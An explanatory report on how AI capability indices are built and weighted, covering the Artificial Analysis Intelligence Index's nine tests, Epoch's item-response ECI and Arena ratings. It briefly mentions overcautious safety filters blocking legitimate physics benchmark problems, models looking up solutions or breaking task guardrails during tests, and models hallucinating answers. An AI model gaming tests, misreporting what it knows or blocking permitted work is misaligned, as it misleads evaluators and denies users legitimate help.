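# What general AI capability indices contain and what their tests measure

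## What a capability index is and how one is built

An AI capability index is a single number that summarises how well an AI model performs on many tests. People use it to compare models and follow progress over time. Three indices come up often in discussions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, publishes ratings that look like chess ratings.

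Artificial Analysis offers its Intelligence Index for comparing language models, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* calls the index more useful for that than any other existing metric. Epoch AI's *Overview* presents the ECI as a way to compare models over longer periods than any single test can cover. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI's method, and some of its safety researchers co-wrote it, but the index belongs to Epoch. Arena ratings reach policy readers through surveys such as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses them to measure the gaps between companies and between countries.

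### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers give to many models to compare them. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems with one right answer, or software faults to repair. If a task takes many steps, the model also needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools and memory and sets limits. In one office-work test, for example, Artificial Analysis gives each model a tool for running code, no internet access and at most 500 turns per task. The score therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. Some benchmarks are held-out tests, meaning that their makers keep the tasks or answers private so that developers cannot train on them.

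Any single benchmark is useful only for a while. It can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good model from an excellent one if both score 100%. According to Epoch AI, a benchmark can compare models only while their scores fall between these extremes, and models now pass through that range quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions chosen to be hard for AI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year, according to Stanford HAI. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score too high for it to separate them.

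In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Their measure compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the gap that chance alone might produce. The count of 29 depends heavily on how they estimate chance. They use the square root of the number of questions, treating a test of 400 questions as though it had only 20, so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate. If the best model scores 95% on such a test and the fifth-best 93%, their saturation index is about 0.93 out of 1, which they class as very high. Counting all 400 questions would lower it to about 0.24, which they class as low. When they checked their results by counting every question, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same class.

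Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tend to be more saturated. Keeping a benchmark private made no visible difference, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so the evidence is weak. Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation can be good news because it may mean that models have mastered the task. They use a separate term, "stagnation", when top models have similar scores well below a benchmark's maximum.

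The usual response is to combine benchmarks. Easy tests separate weak models and hard tests separate strong ones, so together they cover a longer stretch of progress than either could alone. A single total is also much easier to read than forty separate scores. Economists and statisticians have built such totals, called composite indicators, for decades to rank countries and universities. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists these advantages but also warns that a total can hide a serious failing in one dimension and draw attention away from whatever is difficult to measure. The handbook also describes a continuing dispute with people who would rather publish only the separate indicators, mainly because they consider the weights arbitrary.

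### Three constructions

The most familiar construction is a weighted average. With scores *s* and weights *w* that add up to one, the index is *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ and so on. Artificial Analysis builds its index this way, from nine benchmarks in four categories that each count for a quarter. People set those weights, and the choice can decide who wins. Take three invented models and three invented tests, scored out of 100:

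| Model | Maths | Coding | Knowledge | Equal average | Maths-heavy average (60/20/20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 52 | 64.0 | 74.4 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 75 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| C | 75 | 65 | 61 | 67.0 | 70.2 |

The equal average ranks the models B, C, A, and the maths-heavy average ranks them A, C, B, even though their answers are the same. Neither ranking is wrong. A is the better choice for someone who needs help with proofs. The OECD handbook states that all weights, including equal ones, are value judgements.

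The handbook also describes weights as rates of exchange. In the maths-heavy average, one extra point in maths makes up for three lost points in coding, so a very high score in one subject can offset a very low score in another. Index builders who dislike this can multiply the scores and take a root (a geometric mean), which makes a low score harder to offset. The United Nations adopted this method for its Human Development Index in 2010.

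Real rankings vary in how much they depend on the weights. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks for 4,576 models, and found that the leader changed in 38% of random weightings. The model that led under equal weights came 441st on the mathematics test. By contrast, *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run a simulated store, compared seven models under three weightings, and only two adjacent models in the middle of the ranking swapped places. This is probably due in part to the number of models, since a ranking of thousands has many more near-ties that a new weighting can reverse. StoreBench's three weightings were also fairly similar, since each gave at least half of the total to business results.

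Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses item response theory instead of setting weights by hand. This family of statistical models, borrowed from educational testing, estimates test-takers' ability and tests' difficulty together. Here, each AI model gets a capability and each benchmark gets a difficulty. The expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty, and it is 50% when the two are equal.

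A simple example shows how this links models that never took the same test. Suppose that a score of 90% puts a model 2.2 units above a benchmark's difficulty. Model P scores 50% on a medium test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model Q scores 90% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one, so Q and the hard test are both 2.2 units above P. Model R takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so it ties with Q and is also 2.2 units above P, although P and R took no test in common. The real calculation does this for around 40 benchmarks at once and allows for noise. It assumes that one number per model is enough, an assumption that Epoch AI itself calls over-simplified.

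Arena has no fixed set of tasks. It fits its ratings to visitors' votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which Arena's *FAQ* compares to the Elo system in chess. In this model, the chance that one competitor beats another depends only on the gap between their ratings: P(B beats A) = σ(*r*_B − *r*_A), where σ is again an S-shaped curve. Suppose voters prefer B to A three times in four, which is odds of 3 to 1, and prefer C to B equally often. The odds multiply, so the predicted odds of C beating A are 9 to 1, or nine times in ten, even if no voter has compared the two.

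The zero point on such a scale is arbitrary, so percentage differences between scores have no meaning. Arena multiplies the fitted values by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings, a step it describes as "purely cosmetic". In March 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, and Stanford HAI reported the difference as a lead of 2.7%. Without the added 1,000, the same 39-point gap would be a lead of more than 8%, although it would still correspond to the same probability of winning a vote.

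### Nominal and effective weight

A component is a benchmark whose result enters an index. Its nominal weight is the share of the total that the published formula assigns to it, and its effective weight is how much it actually moves the differences between models. The two weights can differ widely. If the knowledge test in the toy table is replaced with an old, saturated one on which A, B and C score 96, 95 and 97, B drops from first place to last. The new test still counts for a third of the equal average, but it can separate two models by at most two thirds of a point in that average, while the maths test can separate them by ten.

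Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, explain the problem with a university dean who wants publications, teaching and office work to count equally and so gives each a weight of one third. If publications have seven times the variance of the other two, and the three are unrelated, publications account for 78% of the variation in the total and the others for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of the others, but that looks like a slip: its own formula gives one ninth, and the three shares have to add up to one.)

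Rescaling all three scores to the same spread does not fully fix this. If teaching and office work correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with publications, teaching and office work each share 66% of their variation with the total, compared with 23% for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts about three times as much as research, even though the formula gives them equal weight.

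The same thing happens in published rankings. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo calculated in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation* that employers' opinions had a nominal weight of 10% in the 2008 *Times Higher Education* university table but 24% of the measured importance. The ratio of staff to students had a weight of 20% and an importance of 9%. Paruolo and colleagues found that the four components of the 2009 Human Development Index were about equally important, although their weights ranged from 11% to 33%. The components rose and fell together so closely that the weights hardly mattered.

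The classic definition of effective weight, from psychological testing, divides the covariance between a weighted component and the total by the variance of the total. These shares add up to one, but some can be negative. In the original toy table, under equal weights, maths has an effective weight of about −1.7, because the models that do best in maths do worst overall. Paruolo and colleagues prefer to measure a component's importance by how much the variance of the index would shrink, on average, if one could hold that component fixed. They also show that sometimes no set of positive weights gives the components the importance that index builders want. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, add a way to separate a component's own influence from the influence that comes from its correlation with other components. If nearly all of a component's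 influence comes from correlation, changing its weight may have very little effect.

AI benchmarks correlate strongly, so this theory applies to them directly. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.96 between two of the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, so an equally weighted average counted nearly the same thing twice. Dropping one of the two is not obviously right, though. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) treats related benchmarks as useful repeat measurements whose combined influence should be limited. The ECI and Arena ratings have no nominal weights to compare with effective ones, but they still depend on people's choices about which benchmarks to include in the ECI and what to ask on Arena.

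### Capability and propensity

A capability index measures only what a model can do when it tries. It does not cover propensity, which is what the model tends to do when left to choose. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refuses to do so. The model would get the same score on a test of its knowledge whether or not it refused such requests.

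Capability and propensity also differ mathematically. More capability should never make success less likely, but a model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), so a model that is too cautious or too willing to take risks chooses badly. The paper's formula multiplies a rising S-curve by a falling one, which gives a range of propensity in which success is likely. Without an upper limit on that range, the falling curve disappears, leaving the ordinary curve of item response theory. Epoch fits a curve of the same form, and a score based on it alone can't show that a model has too much of a propensity.

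In experiments on six families of models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted behaviour better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. The propensities they tested were mostly harmless, such as a preference for red over blue. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tested what models would do with dangerous tools under pressure, found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its propensity to behave safely.

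In practice, capability indices also measure propensities to a small extent. One component of the Intelligence Index penalises a model for answering wrongly when it could have admitted that it did not know, a behaviour close to one of the four propensities in the experiments just described. Another gives no credit for an office task if the model breaks a rule, however much of the task it completes. Arena's voters can reward anything they like in an answer, including its manner.

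## The nine tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and their weights

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. Version 5.0.1, released in November, improved the grading of one physics test and left the weights unchanged. Weights differ within the four categories, and the largest weights among the nine tests are three times the smallest.

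| Category (25% each) | Test | Weight | Tasks | Attempts at each | What grades the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 | Panel of AI judges |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | Software checks |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | AI judge |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | Software tests and an AI judge |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | Software tests |
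| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 | Software tests |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 | 5 | The test makers' grading server |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% (accuracy 10%, non-hallucination 5%) | 3,000 | 1 | AI judge |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | AI judge |

A task's share of the index is its test's weight divided by the number of tasks in that test. On CritPt, solving one more problem on every attempt adds 0.25 points to the index, which runs from 0 to 100. Answering 25 more questions correctly on HLE-Diamond adds the same amount.

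Small tests with large weights also make the total noisier. If the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science are a random sample of all the scientific tasks someone could have written, a score of about 60% has a standard error of up to 6 percentage points, or 0.9 points on the index. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, so a slightly different choice of tasks could plausibly have reversed their order.

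### Knowledge work

AA-Briefcase is Artificial Analysis's own test of office work. Industry experts built four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks and containing thousands of files, including emails, Slack exports, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and board papers. The files are a mix of real and synthetic. The model gets a task description, has to find what it needs in the files, and hands in finished work such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a memo. It can't ask anyone questions while it works.

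The projects span weeks, but Artificial Analysis runs each task separately. A task from a later week may come with standard reference versions of the earlier work, the same for every model, so a model's mistakes from week one don't carry over. This keeps the comparison fair but removes one of the hard parts of a long project.

The grading has three parts. AI judges check each submission against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, and they also compare pairs of submissions, once for depth of analysis and once for presentation. Artificial Analysis converts the criteria results into artificial head-to-head matches and combines the three parts into one Elo rating. The parts can rank models differently. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives results from July, on a slightly older rating scale. In those results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met 41.8% of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 met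 42.3%, yet GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rating was 113 points higher. Its high rating for presentation probably explains part of the gap.

The index converts an Elo rating to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000 before including it in the weighted average. Ratings below 500 count as 0, and ratings above 2500 count as 1. Briefcase contributes up to 15 points to the index, so a gain of 100 Elo raises the Briefcase score by 0.05 and the index by 0.75 points, the same as five more percentage points on FrontierCode. On the usual chess scale, a model rated 100 Elo higher than another wins about 64% of comparisons between them. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which led Briefcase when version 5 came out, had a rating of 1812, worth 9.8 of the 15 points.

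This conversion puts two different kinds of number into the same average. Scores on the other tests depend on how much of the work a model got right, but an Elo rating depends on how a model compares with other models, so it can be high even if none of them does the job well. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 was the best model when the test came out, and it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Today's formula would convert its July rating of 1574 into about 8 index points out of 15, which doesn't mean that it does about half of the job. A strict pass rate would have given it less than half a point, though that measure isn't obviously better, since a draft that meets most of the criteria is useful to someone who can finish it.

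AutomationBench-AA comes from Zapier, a company that links business applications. The model works in simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira, and has 50 turns to find the right functions and make the changes a task requires. Software then checks the final state of the applications. The model's score is the share of objectives it completed, or zero if it broke one of the task's guardrails.

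GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, consists of 100 tasks that draw on 4,592 pages of long professional documents. The model gets the full text, plus images of the pages if it can process images, and answers in a single reply without tools. An answer counts only if an AI judge finds that it meets all of the task's criteria, which average about 13 per task. The best score at launch was 33%. If a model's misses were independent of one another, it would get that score by meeting about 92% of the criteria. Misses probably cluster on the hardest documents, which would make the real share lower, but all-or-nothing scoring still produces low scores from answers that are mostly right.

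### Coding and science

FrontierCode 2.0 is a private test from Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools. The model must make a specified change to a real open-source code repository, well enough that the repository's maintainers would accept it. Hidden tests check whether the code works, and an AI judge grades the rest against a rubric. An attempt scores zero if it fails any check marked "blocking" or if the model looked up the solution. Other attempts can earn partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 46%.

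In Terminal-Bench 4.0, developed by Stanford University researchers, the Laude Institute and open-source contributors, the model has up to 500 steps to complete each job at a command line. The jobs cover software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. Each has its own tests, which run in a separate environment that the model can't access. The model gets credit only if all of them pass. Terminal-Bench-Science has the same format but allows up to 1,000 steps, and scientists wrote its 70 tasks to resemble their own research workflows. The tasks include 19 in the life sciences, 17 in the physical sciences and 17 in the mathematical sciences.

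FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science both have a nominal weight of 15%, but they don't separate models equally well. Claude Opus 5.5 beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the two best models with downloadable weights, by 58 to 32 on the whole index, a gap of 26 points. Terminal-Bench-Science, where the two scored 59% and 13%, contributed 6.9 of those points. FrontierCode, where they scored 46% and 28%, contributed 2.7. Most of the downloadable models that Artificial Analysis ran on Terminal-Bench-Science scored below 10%, so the test mainly measures how far they are behind the leaders and does little to show which of them is better.

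CritPt consists of research-level physics problems. The model has 50 turns and an offline Python environment, and it must submit a number, a formula or a working Python function, which the test makers' server marks right or wrong. The index uses 40 of the full set's 70 problems, leaving out those that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. This lowers every score but leaves more room to measure improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the 40 problems, which would be 84% on the full set if it also solved the other 30.

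### Recall, guessing and exam questions

AA-Omniscience v1.1 has short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory and may decline to answer. An AI judge marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right, makes up 10% of the index. Another 5% comes from the hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. If a model gets 60 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, its hallucination rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

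Very large differences in this rate have small effects on the index. Artificial Analysis published a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late October. At a weight of 5%, a gap of 55 percentage points changes the index by 2.75 points, which a model could make up by scoring 18 percentage points higher on FrontierCode. The two published rates may come from different sets of questions, because Artificial Analysis was switching from version 1 of the test to version 1.1 at about that time, and it does not consider scores on the two versions directly comparable.

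The formula discourages a model from guessing when it has only a 50% chance of being right, though the penalty can be small. Suppose a model gets 1,500 of the 3,000 questions right and 450 wrong, and declines to answer the rest. It gets 5 index points for accuracy and 3.5 for its hallucination rate of 30%. If it guesses on 100 of the questions it had declined and gets half of them right, it gains 0.17 points for accuracy and loses 0.22 for hallucination, a net loss of about 0.06 points. It would need to get about 60 of the 100 right to break even.

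HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. The model has no tools. It must give an explanation, an answer and its confidence in that answer, but the confidence doesn't affect the score. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half. Claude's lead on the test comes entirely from the knowledge half, where it scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%.

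### Regrouping the weights

The four official categories sort the tests by subject. Other groupings give quite different pictures of what the index rewards, and they overlap:

| Type of test | Components | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps with tools (agentic tasks) | Briefcase, AutomationBench, FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench-Science | 60%, or 70% with CritPt |
| Work that involves coding | FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt | 50% |
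| Questions that models answer without tools or documents | Omniscience, HLE-Diamond | 25% |
| Private questions or held-out answers | Briefcase, AutomationBench, FrontierCode, CritPt, Omniscience | 60% |

CritPt's problems look like exam questions, but models solve them over many turns with code, and *AI Model Evaluations*, Artificial Analysis' catalogue of its tests, labels CritPt as agentic. The catalogue also labels both science tests as coding, so half of the index involves programming, although the Coding category accounts for only 25% of the weight. A model that is good at working in a terminal has an advantage in both the science and Coding categories.

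No component is a pure mathematics test. The index used to include problems from a mathematics competition for American high-school students, but Artificial Analysis dropped them in January 2026. The remaining mathematics questions are some of those in HLE-Diamond and the 17 mathematical tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, which are worth about 3.6% of the index. The physics problems in CritPt also require mathematics, but a model that became much better only at proving theorems would score hardly any higher on the index.

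Artificial Analysis (2026) says it gave held-out tests more weight in version 4.2, released in September, partly to prevent gaming. Outsiders can't check the private questions for mistakes, but Artificial Analysis partly makes up for this by publishing a sample of Omniscience questions and a small version of Briefcase.

### AI judges

AI models judge at least part of the work on five tests that together make up 60% of the index. Briefcase uses a panel of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The other four tests, worth 45% of the index, each have an OpenAI model as their only AI judge: GPT-6 Luna for FrontierCode, and GPT-5.6 Luna for GDP.pdf, Omniscience and HLE-Diamond. A judge may prefer work by models from its own family, perhaps because the style is familiar.

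How much this matters depends on what the judge has to decide. On Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, it compares a reply with a known right answer, which leaves little room for taste. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders it had been using on three tests, one each from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, with GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. The update also changed a customer-service test, so the effect of the new grader can't be fully isolated, but a strong bias toward the grader's own model family would probably have shown up.

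Judges have more room for bias when they apply FrontierCode's rubric, and the most when they decide which of two Briefcase submissions has the deeper analysis. Here Artificial Analysis uses a panel of models from three companies. Each decision is made by one judge, drawn so that all the judges get a similar share. For pass-or-fail criteria, the same judge always grades a given criterion, so every tested model is held to the same standard.

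A rough calculation suggests that the panel limits the effect of judges favoring their own family's models. If a judge picks its own family's work 60% of the time when it should pick it 50% of the time, the family's overall win rate rises to only about 53%, because that judge decides a third of the comparisons. This is worth 23 Elo on the usual chess scale, or less than 0.2 index points. But if all three judges favor their own families, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gain, while companies without a judge on the panel, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, lose a little.

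Artificial Analysis looked for this kind of bias on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test outside the index, and found very little. The result is only partly reassuring, because that test used different models as judges and had them mark legal documents against fixed criteria, which leaves a judge less freedom than choosing the better of two analyses.

Some of the judges also don't get the source documents. On Briefcase, the judge that checks the criteria gets the submission but not the source files it cites, and is instructed to accept a citation that is present, specific and well formed, even if it can't look up the source. The judge for GDP.pdf doesn't get the document either. The criteria presumably contain many of the right facts and figures, so a wrong answer on a central point should still fail, but an invented detail that no criterion mentions could easily pass. On the legal test, by contrast,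 AI judges compare each submission with the source documents, and a model gets no credit for a task if its submission contains a single serious fabrication.

### Models with safety filters

Some entries in the index combine answers from two models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (the use of one model's answers to train another). When a filter flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. It happened in about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's own tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*.

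In September, Artificial Analysis listed the next version as "Claude Fable 5.1 (max with fallback)", where "max" is the model's effort setting. The October announcement of version 5 shortens the label to "Claude Fable 5.1 (max)" without explanation.

The effect on the total score is probably modest. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the version of the index in use at the time, and Opus 4.8 scored roughly 3.5 points less. If the redirected tasks were typical, sending 8% of all tasks to Opus 4.8 would lower the score by about 0.3 points. The drop could be larger, because the filters react to a few subjects and the redirected tasks are therefore unlikely to be typical. The score with the fallback is the right one for customers, because it measures the product they would use. It is less suitable for judging how dangerous the underlying model could be, because the filters replace that model's answers in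 the fields most relevant to that judgment.

When a company's safety filter blocks a CritPt problem, no second model answers it, so the problem scores zero. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that blocked questions can lower the scores of proprietary models, but it considers the effect immaterial.

### Exclusions and the case for one number

The index covers mainly English text. Artificial Analysis reports its tests of speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately, including a multilingual index for 16 languages from Spanish to Yoruba. Images play a small part in the index. GDP.pdf includes page images with the text, and 272 of the 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions include a picture. A model that can't read images gets only the words of those questions but is still tested on them, so up to 2.7 index points depend partly on whether a model can read images. Cost and speed are also reported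 separately, although they matter when interpreting a score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort, for about $10 per task, and 35 at low effort, for about $1. Its low-effort score was only three points above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's best score.

Artificial Analysis promotes its single index score to developers choosing a model. It wants the tests to resemble real use, and it replaces them when leading models master them, as it did in September with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These replacements can change the rankings. The results are perhaps the best argument for combining tests. When version 5 came out, six different models led at least one of the nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led three of them, while Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI led Terminal-Bench 4.0 but was 12 points behind on the overall index. A developer who looked only at Terminal-Bench would have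 picked a model that is much weaker on other tests.

The same results show that the best model depends on the job, so Artificial Analysis also publishes indices that reweight these tests for particular fields. Its Engineering Index gives Omniscience a 30% weight, twice its share in the main index, and cuts the weight of the two coding tests from 25% to 15%. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka takes the total from Artificial Analysis but keeps a profile of the category scores beside it to compare models' strengths.

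## How the Epoch Capabilities Index infers weights from scores

Unlike the Intelligence Index, the ECI has no published weights. How much a benchmark counts depends on the scores and differs from one AI model to the next, but it's possible to estimate the weights.

### The curve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They wanted the simplest rule that would connect capability to scores, which is a steady rise from 0% to 100%. The S-shaped curve of item response theory is a smooth version of that rule, and Epoch AI uses it in this form:

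expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope is how fast the expected score rises as capability increases around the 50% point, where capability equals difficulty. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual data, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
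|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The difference between 150 and 145.4, multiplied by 0.21, is 0.97, which the curve converts to 72%. All slopes in Epoch AI's fit are positive, so a more capable model always has a higher expected score.

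A steep slope usually means that a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off with a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all of similar difficulty, the test separates models very well near that level and hardly at all elsewhere. A test with widely varying difficulty works over a longer range but separates models less sharply, because it has few questions at any one level. This difference has a large effect on how much each test counts in the index, even though neither kind is more important.

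### Preparing the scores

Epoch AI adjusts the raw scores before it fits curves to them. On a test with four choices per question, random guessing earns 25%, so Epoch AI rescales the scores to make 25% count as zero, and a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. If Epoch AI knows that some of a test's answers are wrong, it also lowers the score that counts as 100%. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers. A raw score of 57% there counts as 100%, and a raw 30% becomes about 53%.

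Many models have settings that control how long they think, and different companies may host the same model. Epoch AI uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings and hosts. The setting can make a real difference to a model's ECI. An earlier version of the index scored settings separately, and Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an ECI of 142.5 with a large thinking budget and 138.1 in its basic setting.

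Taking the maximum suits an index meant to show the upper end of what a model can do, but it has two side effects. The best scores on different benchmarks can come from different settings, so there may be no single setting that produces all of them. Luck also tends to inflate the highest of several noisy results. If four settings are equally good and each result has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the best of the four will be about 2 points too high on average. More effort often does help, so most of the gain from taking the maximum is probably real, but a model tested in many settings has more chances at a lucky score.

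A model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI. The earlier rule required any four scores, which might all have been close to 100%. A model that qualifies also keeps its other scores, including those near 0% or 100%.

### Noise and the Bayesian fit

Real scores scatter around the curve, partly because tests have a limited number of questions and partly because a single number per model can't explain all the differences in scores. The unexplained differences end up as noise. In the data behind *Interpreting ECI*, for example, two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B and Llama-2-13B, scored 35% and 34% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but their ECIs were 84.5 and 105.4.

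Epoch AI gives every benchmark its own noise level, which is the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%. The scatter shrinks towards the ends of the curve:

standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(p × (1 − p))

Here *p* is the expected score. If a benchmark's noise is 10 percentage points, its scores have a standard deviation of 10 points when the expected score is 50% and 4.4 points when it is 95%. The scores follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. A beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first changes scores of 0 to 0.001 and scores of 1 to 0.999.

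Until late 2026, Epoch AI chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* still uses this method to estimate how well models do in mathematics and in software. The method treats a gap of five percentage points the same on a noisy benchmark as on a precise one.

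On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI's Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry published a report on the switch to a Bayesian model. They say the new model gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between AI models. A Bayesian fit starts from a wide range of possible values and calculates how plausible each combination is, given the scores, instead of finding a single best answer. The standard run produces 4,000 complete sets of values. An AI model's published ECI is its average over all the sets, and the interval around it excludes the lowest and highest 5%.

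The old error bars had a weaker basis, at least in the original paper. Ho and colleagues shifted a model's capability until the total error had grown by 5%, a threshold that doesn't correspond to any particular probability. With 4,000 sets of values, one can find a probability by counting. If model A has a higher capability than model B in 3,600 of them, the probability that A is better is 90%, assuming the formula is right.

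Priors, the ranges the fit starts from, have a modest effect. The priors for capability and difficulty are wide and flat. The fit estimates a typical slope and noise level from all the benchmarks together, so a benchmark with only a few scores gets values near the typical ones unless its own scores clearly support different values.

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, as it is with Arena's ratings. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes would leave all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues solved this by fixing the difficulty and slope of one old benchmark, WinoGrande. For the published index, Epoch AI fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

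For the same reason, overlapping intervals can be misleading. In September 2026, shortly before the switch, GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Both are well above the upper anchor, so part of the uncertainty in each score comes from not knowing exactly how far the whole leading group is from GPT-5. Both models share that part, so it has little bearing on which of them is ahead.

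Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as they do for IQ. This seems right, because a different S-shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, although it would usually leave the models in much the same order.

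### The benchmarks

The index started in 2025 with nearly 40 benchmarks. By September 2026 Epoch AI had 59 of them and was publishing scores for 264 models. It runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes the scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14. Sorted by what they ask for, they look like this:

| What the tests ask for | Number | Benchmarks |
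|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (two versions), FrontierMath Tier 4 (two versions), MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, ProofBench, GSM8K |
| Coding | 9 | Aider Polyglot, CadEval, DeepSWE, FrontierCode, GSO, METR Time Horizons, MirrorCode, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Knowledge | 3 | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA Verified |
| Puzzles, games and images | 9 | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, BALROG, Chess Puzzles, EBR-bench, GeoBench, Mystery Game Puzzles, SimpleBench, VPCT |
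| Computer use and office work | 7 | APEX-Agents, DeepResearchBench, GDPval, OSWorld, OSWorld 2.0, Remote Labor Index, The Agent Company |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | Cybench, ExploitBench |
| AI research | 2 | PostTrainBench, WeirdML |
| Long texts and writing | 2 | Fiction.liveBench, Lech Mazur Writing |
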